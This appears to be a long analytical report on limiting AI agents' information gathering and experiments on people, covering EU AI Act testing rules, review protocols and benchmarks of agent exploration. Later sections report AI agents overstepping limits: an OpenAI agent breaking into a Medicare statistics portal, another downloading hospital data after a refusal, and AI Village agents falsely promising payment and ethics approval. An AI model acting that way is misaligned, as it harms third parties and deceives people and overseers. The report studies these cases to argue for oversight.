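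The American trial SUPPORT shows the danger of assuming that common treatments are interchangeable. It assigned 1,316 extremely premature babies to the lower or upper part of the range of oxygen levels that doctors already used. In the lower group, 19.9% died before leaving the hospital, compared with 16.2% in the upper group. But severe eye disease affected 8.6% of survivors in the lower group and 17.9% in the upper. In 2013, the federal office criticized the consent forms for not properly explaining these risks. Defenders of the trial correctly replied that babies outside it faced the same uncertainty, but many parents would still want a say in a choice that could affect their child's survival or sight.

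The proposal suits an AI tutor that compares two ordinary ways of explaining fractions. It suits a commercial health assistant less well, because users' duty to contribute depends on their benefiting in return. A patient may use the same hospital for decades, while a company can raise its prices, close the service or keep its findings secret.

### European law on testing AI

The European Union's AI Act comes closer than American law to requiring approval for company tests. It generally exempts research and testing done before a system reaches the market, but according to the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws, the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Article 60 sets the rules for real-world tests of high-risk systems outside regulatory sandboxes, which are controlled programs that authorities supervise. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, education and access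 to essential services.

*Article 60*, as published by activeMind.legal, requires the developer to get a national authority's approval for a testing plan. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law forbids approval by silence. A test can last up to six months and can be extended once, for up to six more. Qualified people must oversee it and be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. After a serious incident, the developer must report it and either reduce the danger at once or stop the test.

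*Article 61* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires informed consent, and subjects must be told the test's purpose, its duration, their right to withdraw and how to have the system's decisions reversed. Unlike the Common Rule, it has no general waiver for low-risk studies. Article 60 makes an exception only for law enforcement, when asking for consent would prevent the test, and the test must then not harm the subjects.

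The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended these rules in July 2026, extending Article 60 to more products, including medical devices. It also added Article 60a, which lets member states permit real-world tests of AI in products under separate safety laws, such as cars and aircraft. These tests must meet most of Article 60's conditions, but not the requirement that people be able to reverse the system's decisions. That omission is understandable for cars, because nobody can undo braking, but it removes a safeguard where mistakes are most likely to be permanent.

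The same regulation postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. *Digital Omnibus on AI* lists the delays as August 2026 to December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring, and August 2027 to August 2028 for regulated products. Member states also have until August 2027 to open their sandboxes. The regulation did not postpone the rules on real-world testing in Articles 60 and 61, which have applied since 2 August 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing and AI regulatory sandbox* gives the same date for the extended testing provisions.

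These articles cover tests of an AI system, not experiments that the system runs. *Article 60*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines such a test as a temporary trial to check whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and requires it to take place before the system reaches the market. Article 60 does not apply to an AI tutor that starts experimenting on its students after going on sale. It also does not apply to most chatbots, because the Act does not class them as high-risk.

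### When the experimenter is an AI agent

Ethics review assumes that a person writes a plan, a committee reads it, and the person then carries it out. An AI agent can depart from this pattern in several ways.

An AI system can run thousands of tests too small to attract attention. Suppose each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of seriously upsetting a user who takes part. A review board might reasonably call any one of them minimal risk, but a user who takes part in 1,000 of them has an almost 10% chance of being seriously upset at least once. Because the Common Rule judges the risk of each study separately, dividing a program into small enough studies could make all of it look safe.

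The design can also change during the test. Under the Common Rule, investigators may not change an approved study without the board's permission, except to remove an immediate danger. Adaptive methods can still be allowed. If the board approves Thompson sampling between two teaching strategies, the plan already covers changes in how often the tutor uses each one, but a third strategy that the tutor invents during the test is a new experiment. The distinction can be hard to draw with a language model, because it produces new text each time, even when it follows an approved strategy. Hurst admits that, as a reviewer, she might not have foreseen that the Zurich system would pose as a trauma therapist.

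The Common Rule makes investigators responsible for obtaining consent, but there may be no investigator when an AI agent decides by itself to try something on users. The agent's operators could say that they planned no research. The sensible answer is to treat whoever gave the agent the power to experiment as the investigator, and to require that a person be named before the agent gets that power.

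Finally, subjects may never learn that they took part, and the agent may not know whether they consented. The profiling system in Zurich had no obvious way to check the false statement about consent in its instructions. Agents can also mislead participants. One promised them an ethics approval that its study did not have. Proof of consent and approval should therefore come from a record that neither the agent nor the person instructing it can alter.

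### Approving acts, approving limits and auditing

The strictest form of review is to approve every test separately. This makes sense for a rare and dangerous experiment, but it takes too much time when tests are frequent. If an AI tutor proposes 1,000 tests a week and each takes ten minutes to review, the reviews would take 167 hours, enough work for four full-time reviewers. The reviewers would probably start approving tests by habit, and because they would see each test alone, they could miss the accumulated risk to one student. The Zurich researchers, who wanted their experiment to succeed, said that they had checked every comment by hand for harmful content, yet they let the invented rape survivor through.

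Auditing afterward takes less work, and the auditor can see what the agent actually did. But it cannot protect the first people harmed, and it depends on complete logs. It can also miss rare problems. If ten of the 1,000 tests are harmful and an auditor examines 50 at random, the auditor has a 60% chance of missing all ten. Auditors do better if they can look first at complaints, unusual messages and users who took part in many tests.

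A middle option is for a committee to approve a protocol that sets which kinds of test an agent may run, who may take part, how many tests each person can undergo and when a test must stop. The agent can act freely within these limits but needs new approval to go beyond them. In the earlier example, limiting each user to ten tests a year would reduce the yearly chance of serious upset from almost 10% to 0.1%.

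Product regulators already use a similar method. The US Food and Drug Administration lets manufacturers of AI medical devices submit a "predetermined change control plan", which describes future changes to the software and how the manufacturer will test them. If the agency accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The EU's AI Act likewise allows some systems to keep learning after a safety assessment, provided the developer specified the changes in advance. Both schemes cover changes to a product, so a protocol for experiments would also need rules on consent and debriefing.

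AI could do part of the reviewing. *SafeScientist* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a research agent with a built-in ethical reviewer and monitors for its instructions, tool use and discussions with other agents. The paper reports that this agent improved safety by 35% over earlier research agents without making the research worse. But the 240 test tasks concern hazardous science, which requires different judgment from deciding whether a student should be in an experiment. A reviewer built into the agent is also under the operator's control and may share the agent's blind spots. It could reject bad proposals or check that a test stays within its limits, but it should not set those limits.

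Of these forms, a bounded protocol is the best default for an agent that runs many small tests. Anything outside the protocol should need separate approval, and there should be audits to check that the bounds work. The committee should include people from outside the company and someone who represents those affected, such as a teacher or a forum's moderator. It must also have the power to reject an experiment, which the committee in Zurich lacked.

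## Do current AI agents notice what their information gathering does?

An agent can stay within an approved protocol only if it recognizes which of its acts the protocol covers. This is easy to recognize when the agent assigns students to two teaching strategies, but harder when it only opens a file. Most tests of AI agents reward finding information, and looking unnecessarily wastes time or money at worst. Zhang's artificial worlds, published in November 2026, are an exception, because looking can remove an option the agent needs.

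### Records better left unread

Each of the 60 worlds is a short story with a goal. In one, a troupe plans to perform a dragon dance at a parade on Sunday. The dance will happen only if someone loaded the dragon's head onto the troupe's van on Saturday and the troupe gathers at the right gate. The agent knows that people forget the head 7 times in 10 and that the right gate is equally likely to be east or west. It can read records, then travel back once to Saturday, where it can load the head itself and tell the troupe which gate to use.

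Whatever the agent has read must remain true. The parade notice names the gate, so the agent should read it. But a photo taken after the van left shows whether the head was still in the hall, and if the agent sees it there, it can no longer go back and load it. An agent that reads only the notice always succeeds, while one that reads nothing has to guess the gate and succeeds half the time. An agent that looks at the photo succeeds only if someone had loaded the head anyway, which limits its success rate to 30%.

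Half of the worlds contain a trap like this photo. In another 15, the agent has to read a particular record to do well, and reading it blocks nothing the agent needs. In the last 15, reading the important record blocks a change but is still worthwhile. An agent that avoids traps only by reading less would do worse in these other worlds.

Zhang ran five models through 20,520 episodes. In the worlds with traps, they did as follows:

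| Model | Read the trap | Succeeded | Read the trap when every record carried a reminder | Succeeded with the reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 4% | 89% | 0% | 91% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 28% | 82% | 3% | 89% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 39% | 76% | 6% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 56% | 67% | 1% | 91% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 72% | 45% | 70% | 47% |
| Best possible policy | 0% | 91% | 0% | 91% |

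Sonnet's 67% is about what it could have expected if it had read nothing and then made the best choice (66%). Sonnet is a larger model from the same family as Haiku, but it read the trap twice as often. It also wrote less than half as much before each action, which may partly explain the difference, although Zhang did not test this.

Haiku, Luna and Sonnet seem to have understood the rule. When Zhang told them that reading only provides information, they played the same worlds almost perfectly. When a trap had blocked the change they needed, Haiku and Luna almost never attempted it. Sonnet attempted it about two-fifths of the time, but nearly always wrote that it would fail. But the models failed to apply the rule before they looked. In a world about framing some scrolls, Haiku worked out that acting immediately would succeed 60% of the time, and that the task would be lost if a photo showed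 the scrolls unframed, which was 70% likely. It then read the photo without comparing the 60% chance of success from acting immediately with the 30% chance after looking.

The reminder was a single sentence under every record, including harmless ones, warning that reading the record "can make some changes impossible". It did not name the change, but it worked about as well for these three models as notes that listed what each record would block. The models still read the records they needed at least 95% of the time. A similar sentence placed once in the general rule removed only a third to a half of their trap reads. GPT-4o-mini, a much older model, did not benefit from any of the warnings.

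This suggests an easy safeguard, which is to put a warning on each tool, where the agent will see it when deciding whether to look. Zhang proposes this but did not test it, and Kovalenko and Redchych found that hints about effects in tool documentation made no measurable difference. Zhang also did not try the reminder in the worlds where a record blocks something but is worth reading anyway, so it could make agents too cautious there.

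We can infer little about ordinary work from these percentages. Claude Opus 5.5 drafted the worlds under Zhang's direction, and copies of the same model checked them, but no other people have validated them yet. Rewording the rule without changing its meaning raised Sonnet's rate of trap reads from 56% to 77% and lowered Luna's from 39% to 25%. The finding more likely to hold up is that a model can have the information that looking has a consequence, and reason correctly about it afterwards, yet fail to take it into account when choosing whether to look.

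Real tasks could be harder than this test, because databases rarely come with an explanation of what a search will do. They could also be easier, because models have been trained on many stories about people who regretted asking an employer a question, and far fewer about this kind of time travel. Zhang's traps reduce only the agent's own chance of success, so the test does not show whether an agent would refrain from looking when looking would harm someone else.

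### An experiment with no groups to compare

Other people did bear a small burden when AI agents tried to run a study on human subjects in 2025. The agents belonged to the AI Village, a public project in which models from several companies each get a computer, internet access and a shared chat. The organizers had asked them to design, run and write up the study, as Tekofsky describes in *Research Robots*.

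The agents chose to study how far people trust recommendations from AI. Claude Opus 4.1 called for 90 experimental conditions and 126 participants. After two weeks, the agents had recruited 39 people, mostly through emails and a post on Twitter, and then discovered that the survey contained no experimental condition. According to AI Digest's *Design, run and write up a human subjects experiment*, a summary written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agents had asked for the last digit of each person's birth year to sort participants into 18 groups, but had never set up the sorting. No set of answers could have settled the question, so nothing justified taking even a few minutes of each participant's time, and a review board would have had reason to reject the study for that alone.

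More seriously, the agents' drafts promised participants money and confidentiality that the agents could not provide. GPT-5 wrote a separate survey that falsely promised payment and mentioned an ethics review board, but it never showed it to anyone. The organizers asked the agents to choose a design without such promises and pointed out that confidentiality was impossible because the Village is public. The agents then removed the promise of confidentiality and warned people that anyone could read their answers. They had probably imitated the usual wording of a consent form without checking whether it was true of their own study.

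Agents have become much more capable since then. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering without human help. An agent that can do this would be less likely to forget to assign people to groups.

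The original authors still rejected both of the papers the agents produced. The agents had rushed through their early exploration in a few hours, ignoring explicit instructions about how long to explore. They tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and left more than half of their budget for model use unspent. The main runs used Claude Opus 4.8, and a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol showed nearly all the same faults. The developers of both models have since released stronger ones, which may do better.

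The Village's organizers could correct the false promises because the agents were slow and people were watching them. That slowness was an accidental protection, and better engineering removes it. An agent that can build a survey and recruit thousands of people in an afternoon could make the same promises before anyone reads the form. And if agents ignore instructions about how long to explore, a protocol for experiments needs limits that the software enforces as well as written instructions.

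### Asking and exploring too little

The rushed exploration in those projects shows the opposite fault, which several other tests have measured. JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Explore*, gave models three search problems with a limited number of tries. In one, the model must find the highest point of a hidden curve by choosing positions and learning the height at each. The curve has many moderate hills and one tall, narrow peak. A simple program used 80% of its tries on positions spread across the whole range, then searched near the best one. With 36 tries, it reached an average of 94% of the maximum height, compared with 85% for GPT-5. Most of the other models did much worse, and some used nearly all their tries around the first hill they found.

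GPT-5 fell further behind in a search through a branching tree, where some branches look promising at first but lead nowhere. It achieved 58% of the maximum reward, compared with 94% for a simple program. The models did better when the same number of tries was divided among several independent runs. JafariRaviz and colleagues proved that dividing the tries cannot help an ideal searcher on these problems, so the improvement is further evidence that the models were settling on an answer too early. These models are more than a year old, but newer ones show a related weakness when they have to get information from a person.

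*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Ask2Decide, a benchmark of 43 planning tasks, such as assigning drivers to routes. The agent receives a request and incomplete records, while an "operator" knows what has changed that day. For example, vehicle 1 may have to return by 10:00, which changes the best plan. Vehicle 2 may have to return by 10:40, which sounds just as important but doesn't change it.

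Software calculates how much each missing fact matters:

Δ = minₓ max{loss of plan x without the fact, loss of plan x with the fact}

The loss is the fraction by which a plan falls short of the best one, or 1 if the plan can't be carried out. Δ is therefore the worst loss the agent risks if it doesn't ask and chooses the safest plan. If the same plan is best whatever the answer, Δ is zero and the question is useless. The value of a question also depends on what the agent has learned. The return time of vehicle 1 has a Δ of 0.353 for an agent that knows only the records, but 0.007 for one that knows everything else.

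Tang and colleagues tested four models, including GPT-6.1 Sol. When the models received every fact at the start, 5% to 28% of their first plans were impossible to carry out. When they had to ask for the facts, 58% to 98% were. Before submitting a first plan, they uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of the similar-sounding facts that did not. These ranges leave out GLM-5.3 Flash, which asked hardly any questions. On most of the largest tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked an average of 11 questions but learned only 37% of the facts that mattered. Telling it to ask more would have taken more of the operator's time and might not have produced a better plan.

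The test probably exaggerates the difficulty in one respect. The operator answers only questions about a specific item, while a real dispatcher would usually also answer "Is there anything else I should know?" But people can also be less forthcoming than the simulated users that developers often rely on. In 79 sessions with human operators, people who had just seen a wrong plan left out the fact needed to correct it in 43% of their replies, compared with 7% for an ordinary simulated user. Tang and colleagues therefore built a simulated operator that imitates the human replies and used it to compare the four models.

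An agent that asks too few questions can still experiment on people. GLM-5.3 Flash asked fewer than one question per task, but its average loss fell from 0.98 to 0.62 after the operator rejected its plans and allowed up to two revisions. The rejections gave it information it could have asked for. In a real dispatch office, such an agent might learn about the 10:00 deadline by sending out a driver who cannot meet it, when a question would have taken only a few seconds of the dispatcher's time.

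Agents can learn to explore more. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained agents in simulated households, science laboratories and a crafting game. They rewarded the agent for completing tasks in some rounds, and in others gave it no task and rewarded it for the share of important places, objects and possible actions it discovered. The trained agents could then explore an unfamiliar environment, write a summary of what they found, and use it to complete a task. Ye and colleagues report that this substantially improved the agents' performance.

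This kind of reward is reasonable in a simulated kitchen, where opening every cupboard harms nobody, but the same reward in a hospital's computer system would reward an agent for opening every patient's file. Zhang cites two recent evaluations that penalize agents for accessing data their task doesn't require, and training that rewards exploration needs a similar penalty. Zhang also cites work in which models paid for checks that could not change their decision. The same kind of model can therefore look too much and ask too little, because both faults come from misjudging what the information is worth. Telling models to be more curious or more cautious in general would tend to reduce one fault and worsen the other.

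### Agents that went too far for data

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent that staff had asked to research public spending on medicine broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that the agent obtained public and non-public files. It had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

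OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or other personal information, or deleted anything. But the agent had read parts of the portal's internal files and created a small test file, so its search for data also changed the system. Because of the search, Services Australia's security staff had to investigate, and the government set up a taskforce and ordered an urgent review.

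Nobody noticed the breach when it happened, so nobody could respond. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. If the agent had taken personal records, the people affected would not have known during those 83 days.

*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes another case besides the Medicare breach. An agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission, after the site had initially refused its request. In its written reasoning, the agent questioned several times whether its actions were "ethical", but it continued. A reminder like Zhang's might not have stopped it, because the agent had already raised the problem. Stopping would also have meant failing the task, whereas heeding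 the reminder in Zhang's worlds improves a model's chance of success.

Training can make this worse if a grader rewards answers regardless of how the agent obtained them, because the agent then learns to get past refusals. Another AI model graded the agent's work on the hospital data and marked some of the resulting answers as correct. OpenAI says it has since improved its grading, extended its monitoring and blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation.

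By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had disclosed 19 incidents, not all of which involved a search for information. The count does not measure how often agents overstep in this way, because the company found many of the cases only months later and may have missed others. The Medicare agent was an internal model without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public products, so a customer's agent might have stopped sooner. But the Medicare agent was doing ordinary desk research, which few people would have thought to submit to an ethics committee.

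## Which limits suit which kinds of information gathering?

A rule that covered only formal experiments would not have stopped the search that ended in the Medicare portal, so limits on information gathering have to cover even ordinary reading and become stricter as an agent's actions have wider effects. Designers can give every harm a numerical weight and include it in the value-of-information calculation, keep that calculation but add fixed constraints such as a ban on deception, or require outside approval for actions above some threshold.

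### Where each kind of limit fails

Giving every harm a numerical penalty is the most flexible method, because it lets an agent accept a small risk for a large benefit. But the expected penalty for a rare harm depends on a probability that the agent usually cannot check. Suppose the assistant in the running example can get perfect information, worth 0.06 successes, from a single query. It estimates a 1 in 100,000 chance that the query will expose someone's diagnosis, which its designers rate as badly as 1,000 lost successes. The expected harm is then 0.01 successes, so the query looks worthwhile. If the true chance is 1 in 1,000, the expected harm is a whole success, far more than the information is worth. The assistant could easily miss this error, because even at the higher risk, 1,000 queries have a 37% chance of causing no leaks. It would need about 300,000 queries without a leak to be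 95% confident that the chance is below 1 in 100,000.

Fixed constraints rule out some acts before the agent weighs their harms and benefits. An agent that may never deceive users, for example, doesn't have to estimate how much harm a deception would do. But these constraints are hard to word. A literal ban on irreversible tests would forbid a biopsy, because it permanently removes tissue, while a ban on false statements would still allow leading questions that contain no falsehood. Almost any act carries some risk of permanent harm, so a ban on all such risk would forbid nearly everything. A limit on the risk of each act wouldn't limit the number of acts, so small risks could add up. A workable constraint specifies the harm, limits each person's total risk, and defines what that person may agree to.

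Outside approval can catch mistakes that the designers did not foresee, but only if the agent asks for it, and an agent doing desk research may not realize that its next step needs approval. The reviewer may also know only what the agent describes. The request itself can cause harm too. If an assistant asks a manager to approve a query about an employee's illness, the manager learns that the employee may be ill.

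These methods fail in different circumstances, so they work better together. Constraints can rule out the acts that nobody should weigh, and the agent can use the sum to choose among the rest. The software around the agent can then send actions to a reviewer based on features it can detect without the agent's judgment: whether a message leaves the approved systems, whether it reaches a new person, or whether the agent is randomly assigning people to options.

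### From reading to experimenting

| Information-gathering act | Usual limit | Reasons for a stricter limit |
|---|---|---|
| Reading records | Access permissions set before the task begins | The record concerns someone outside the task, or reading it would remove an option |
| Querying an outside service | Approved services only, with no more detail than the query needs | The query identifies a person |
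| Asking the user | The answer must be worth the user's effort | The question is sensitive or could steer the answer |
| Asking someone else | The user's permission | The question could harm the person asked or reveal something unwelcome |
| Probing without notice | Advance agreement to that kind of probe | The person's reaction could be dangerous |
| Experimenting on people | An approved protocol | The test goes beyond the protocol |

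An agent cannot know how useful a confidential record is until it reads the record, and by then any breach of privacy has happened. Someone else therefore has to decide beforehand which records the task requires. Approving each record separately would be impractical for an agent that opens thousands of them.

When the agent queries an outside service, it can often leave out the dangerous detail. For example, a health assistant can look up a rare disease without naming the patient. If a service refuses a request, the agent may ask a person for access, but it should not try to get around the refusal.

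Unlike a question to the user, a question to a third party can harm the user without the user ever seeing it. A job applicant, for example, should decide whether an assistant calls their current employer.

Some probes work only if people do not notice them, but people can still agree to them in advance. A tutor could tell students at the start of the year that a few of its questions check for guessing, without marking which ones. A self-driving car cannot get advance agreement from the driver in the next lane, so it should probe only with movements that would be safe even if that driver did not notice them.

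### When a question is worth the user's time

The value-of-information sum suits questions to users better than any other act on the scale. The user can see the question and refuse to answer it, so a wrong estimate usually costs a few seconds. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turned the sum into a rule that a language-model agent can apply during a conversation:

NetVoI(q) = Σ_y P(y | q) × V(b_y) − V(b) − c

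Here q is a possible question and y is a possible answer. b stands for the agent's current credences about what the user wants or needs, and b_y for its credences after hearing y. V is the expected utility of the best act given a set of credences, and c is the utility lost to the user's effort.

The agent considers several yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions. It uses the language model to estimate how likely each answer is and how that answer would change the agent's credences. The agent asks the question with the highest net value, updates its credences and repeats. Once no question has a positive net value, it acts. Because it looks only one question ahead, it can miss two questions that are useful only as a pair. In the running example, a two-person test was useful even though a one-person test was not.

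Dong and colleagues tested the method on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are both now old models. The tasks were to guess one of 100 animals, diagnose one of 15 diseases, choose a flight for someone, and shop based on a vague request. A correct animal guess was worth 1 point and a correct diagnosis 10. The researchers compared the method with agents that never asked questions, asked a fixed number, asked when they felt unsure, or kept asking until their confidence passed a threshold.

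With a penalty of 0.05 points per question, GPT-4.1 earned 9.1 points for every ten animal games and one diagnosis when it used Dong and colleagues' method. It earned 8.3 with the best fixed number of questions and 7.8 with the best confidence threshold. Dong and colleagues report that, across all the tasks, their method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though only the alternatives had been tuned for each task.

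Stakes matter in deciding how many questions an agent should ask. An agent that waited for 90% confidence asked 17 questions to identify an alpaca, while the new method had the right answer after eight. With a patient, the first agent stopped after nine questions and gave a wrong diagnosis, while the new method continued to a thirteenth question and changed the diagnosis.

The method did worst when the penalty for asking questions was high. With a penalty of 0.10 points per question, Gemini scored 1.4 points using the method, compared with 2.3 for the best alternative. At 0.20 points per question, it lost about 1 point, while an agent that asked nothing neither gained nor lost points. One likely reason is the optimizer's curse. The agent always picks the question with the highest estimated value, so it tends to pick questions whose value it has overestimated.

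The researchers also chose the penalty c, which was the same for every question and covered only effort. A question about someone's symptoms can also reveal private facts, and Dong and colleagues want users to be able to decline. Zheng and colleagues found that clarifying questions can also make people check answers less carefully. A developer could include these harms in c, but would first have to measure them.

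The models' credences were less reliable for diseases than for animals, so the calculation was weaker where mistakes matter more. Medical AI assistants must therefore always ask some questions, whatever the result. For example, an assistant about to recommend penicillin should ask about a penicillin allergy even if it considers one very unlikely.

### Substitutes for a live test

No user can tell the assistant how often an untried option works. Before the assistant tries the option on users, its operators should check whether they can find this out from past records, simulated users or volunteers.

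Off-policy evaluation, the method behind Agarwal and colleagues' Decision Service, uses records of past choices to estimate how a different policy would have performed:

estimated success rate = (1/n) × Σ (success / logged probability)

The sum covers the records where the logged choice matches the new policy's choice, n is the total number of records, and a success counts as 1. Suppose a service gave the new option to a random 5% of 10,000 users, and 200 of those 500 succeeded. Each success is divided by 0.05 and so counts as 20, which makes the estimate 4,000/10,000, or 40%. Such an estimate would typically be off by about 3 percentage points with 10,000 records and about 9 with 1,000.

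If nobody has ever received the new option, there are no matching cases. A prediction model can estimate the result instead, but then the answer comes from the model's assumptions. Long conversations cause a milder version of the same problem. If an old and a new tutor make the same choice half the time, only about 1 in 1,000 old conversations will match the new tutor's choices for ten turns in a row.

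Records also mislead when people made the choices for reasons that nobody wrote down. Suppose a clinic's known treatment works for 80% of mildly ill patients and 40% of severely ill ones, while a new treatment works for 60% and 20%. The new treatment is 20 points worse in both groups. But if nine out of ten patients who receive it are mildly ill, and nine out of ten who receive the known treatment are severely ill, the recorded success rates will be 56% for the new treatment and 44% for the known one. If the clinic recorded how ill each patient was, an analyst can correct for this. If it didn't, adding more records will make the wrong answer look more certain without correcting it.

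Simulated users are language models that play the part of people. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), Anthis, Burke and colleagues gave such models invented life stories and had AI agents interview them, then negotiate policies on their behalf. In 1,000 discussions of how to govern swarms of AI agents, every group reached agreement at the earliest possible point. Real disagreement appeared only when the researchers switched the task to dividing a fixed budget, where more money for one priority meant less for another. They do not treat the simulations as forecasts of how people would behave, and they later ran the process with 746 human participants.

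Simulated users are useful for finding a confusing form, a missing control group or a task too easy to be informative, without wasting a real person's time. But they are poor evidence about effects on people. The tutoring system of Chang and colleagues favored the Feynman strategy after training on simulated students, then switched to Coach after learning from real ones. If the assistant in the running example simulated a million patients using its own credences, the new option would succeed for 52% of them, but that result would only repeat what the assistant already believed.

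Volunteers provide real evidence and know that they are taking part, but they may differ from other users. Suppose a fifth of users are enthusiastic about the new option, and it succeeds for 80% of them and 30% of the rest, or 40% of users overall. If only enthusiasts volunteer, the measured success rate will be 80%, and the assistant may adopt an option that fails most of its users. Randomly assigning the volunteers to the options gives a fair comparison for people like them. Before extending the result to others, the operators should check it on a small group of ordinary users who have also agreed to take part.

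### A protocol for experiments on people

If none of these substitutes can answer the question, an experiment may be justified. Operators who want an agent to run one should do the following and submit the result to an independent committee:

- State which decision the result will change, and why existing evidence cannot settle it.
- List every option the agent may assign. Informed people must be able to defend each one for those who will receive it.
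- Cap the number of people exposed, counting all copies of the system together, and limit each person's total risk from all its tests.
- Get consent that fits the stakes, from a clear notice with a way to opt out to a signed agreement.
- Decide in advance which results will end the test, including signs of harm as well as success.
- Name a person who is responsible for the test and can stop it at any time.

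The cap should depend on how many people the test needs, not on how many might benefit later. Otherwise the operators of a popular service could justify exposing almost any number of people. In the running example, a stopping rule could end the test after fewer than 20 people on average, but an unlucky series of results could prolong it. A cap of 100 would then end the test at 100 people. The software that assigns the options should enforce the cap.

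A small cap on the number of people in a test makes rare harms easy to miss. If the new option seriously harms 1 person in 1,000, a test on 100 people has a 90% chance of showing no such harm. The operators should therefore adopt a successful option in stages and keep looking for problems. By the time 3,000 people have received it, there is a 95% chance that at least one case will have appeared.

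The named person needs enough information to use the power to stop, including complaints and unusual messages as well as the success rates the agent reports. If that person becomes unavailable, the agent should stop enrolling people until someone else takes over.

Operators could also use AI to consult many users about a protocol. In the human study by Anthis and colleagues, participants preferred having an AI agent represent them in a discussion over giving their views to a single AI that decided alone, but most preferred to take part themselves. In the simulations, agents instructed to write longer messages or cooperate less had more influence. Such agents could help a committee hear from more people, but the committee would still need human representatives and should not treat an agent's influence as evidence that its view is popular.

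### What developers' rules cover

AI developers have published rules for their models, mostly about how to carry out a task for someone. In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* gives the aim as good judgment in situations that instructions do not cover, along with faithfulness to human intent and oversight.

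In the 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) already instructed models to work out which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals, and to ask for clarification where appropriate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared that version with the new one and found more guidance in the new one. Under the new version, GPT should check with people when it expects that they might reject their own request on reflection, and it should not get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden act.

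The new version also requires GPT to treat the side effects of its actions as real, even if a task looks like a simulation or a test, unless someone explicitly instructs it otherwise. This rule is valuable for agents that search for information, because a website that seems to be part of an exercise may belong to a real agency. But Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI lets users override the general principle on controlling side effects. That is reasonable when the effects fall on the user, but less so when they fall on other people, who have not agreed to them. Those people have to rely on other parts of the Spec. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists among them a duty to account for foreseeable consequences and to consider the circumstances of those affected.

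OpenAI also sells agents called dots, which work continuously in the background. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), users define what their dots may do on their own, and a separate check runs before a dot acts. This combines a limit on scope with a form of review.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, relies more on character and judgment than on rules. Under it, Claude should avoid long waits for human input where it can, for example by making its choices easy to reverse and continuing to work, but it should be readiest to pause just before a potentially destructive action. Microsoft's draft code of conduct, from September 2026, is stricter about scope. Under the draft, a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules, which is the right instruction for an agent that a website has refused access.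 Microsoft had not used the draft in training at the time of publication.

None of these rules sets out when an agent may give people different options in order to learn from the results. They mostly protect the person who gives the agent a task, but in an experiment that person may be the operator, with the user as the subject. The general duties of honesty offer users some protection, because a user who asks for the best advice and receives a random choice has been misled unless they knew this could happen. But those duties do not determine how many people an agent may expose or what experts must think of the options. Developers could close much of this gap with a rule that an agent may not assign options to people to learn from the results unless an approved protocol covers the test.

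Written rules also work only as well as models follow them. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, quotes OpenAI's acknowledgment that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". OpenAI reports that its later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s on its own test of compliance with an earlier version of the spec. Scores in that range are too low for a rule that is the only safeguard on a medical test, though they may be good enough for rules about tone.

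### One assistant, two sets of stakes

Suppose the assistant in the running example suggests recipes, where a failure means a dull dinner, and recommends treatments for an infection, where a failure means the infection persists. In both cases, the known option has a 60% chance of success and the new one has an expected 52% chance.

A question about the user's circumstances might raise the chance of success by 6 percentage points and take 0.1 points of effort to answer. If a good dinner is worth 1 point, the net value of the question is 0.06 − 0.1 = −0.04, so the assistant should suggest a recipe without asking. If a cure is worth 10 points, the net value is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, and the assistant should ask. If a recipe assistant asked anyway, to be safe, it would take ten seconds from each user, or about 2,800 hours from a million users. A medical assistant that didn't ask, to avoid bothering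 people, would miss 60,000 cures per million patients.

The sum separates the two cases here because the effort of answering stays the same while the stakes rise, but it doesn't separate the two experiments. A 100-person test has an expected loss of 8 successes and an expected gain of 60,000 across a million later users. Whether a cure is worth 10 or 10,000 times as much as a good dinner, the loss and the gain grow by the same factor. The sum therefore supports both tests equally, so any difference in how the operators treat them has to come from the other limits.

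For the recipes, those limits can be light. The operators can tell users that the assistant sometimes tries new suggestions, and let them opt out. One general protocol can cover hundreds of these tests, and the operators don't need to survey chefs to see whether they disagree. The assistant still needs one fixed constraint, which is never to suggest an ingredient that a user cannot eat.

The infection test needs much stricter limits. The assistant should not test the new treatment on patients unless a reasonable minority of experts prefer it. Laboratory work or records from other clinics might change some experts' minds. Even with that support, patients would have to know that the assistant expects the new treatment to do worse. A doctor would have to follow each patient and switch treatments if the infection did not improve. If the infection could kill before a switch would help, the committee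 should demand stronger evidence before anyone receives the new treatment.

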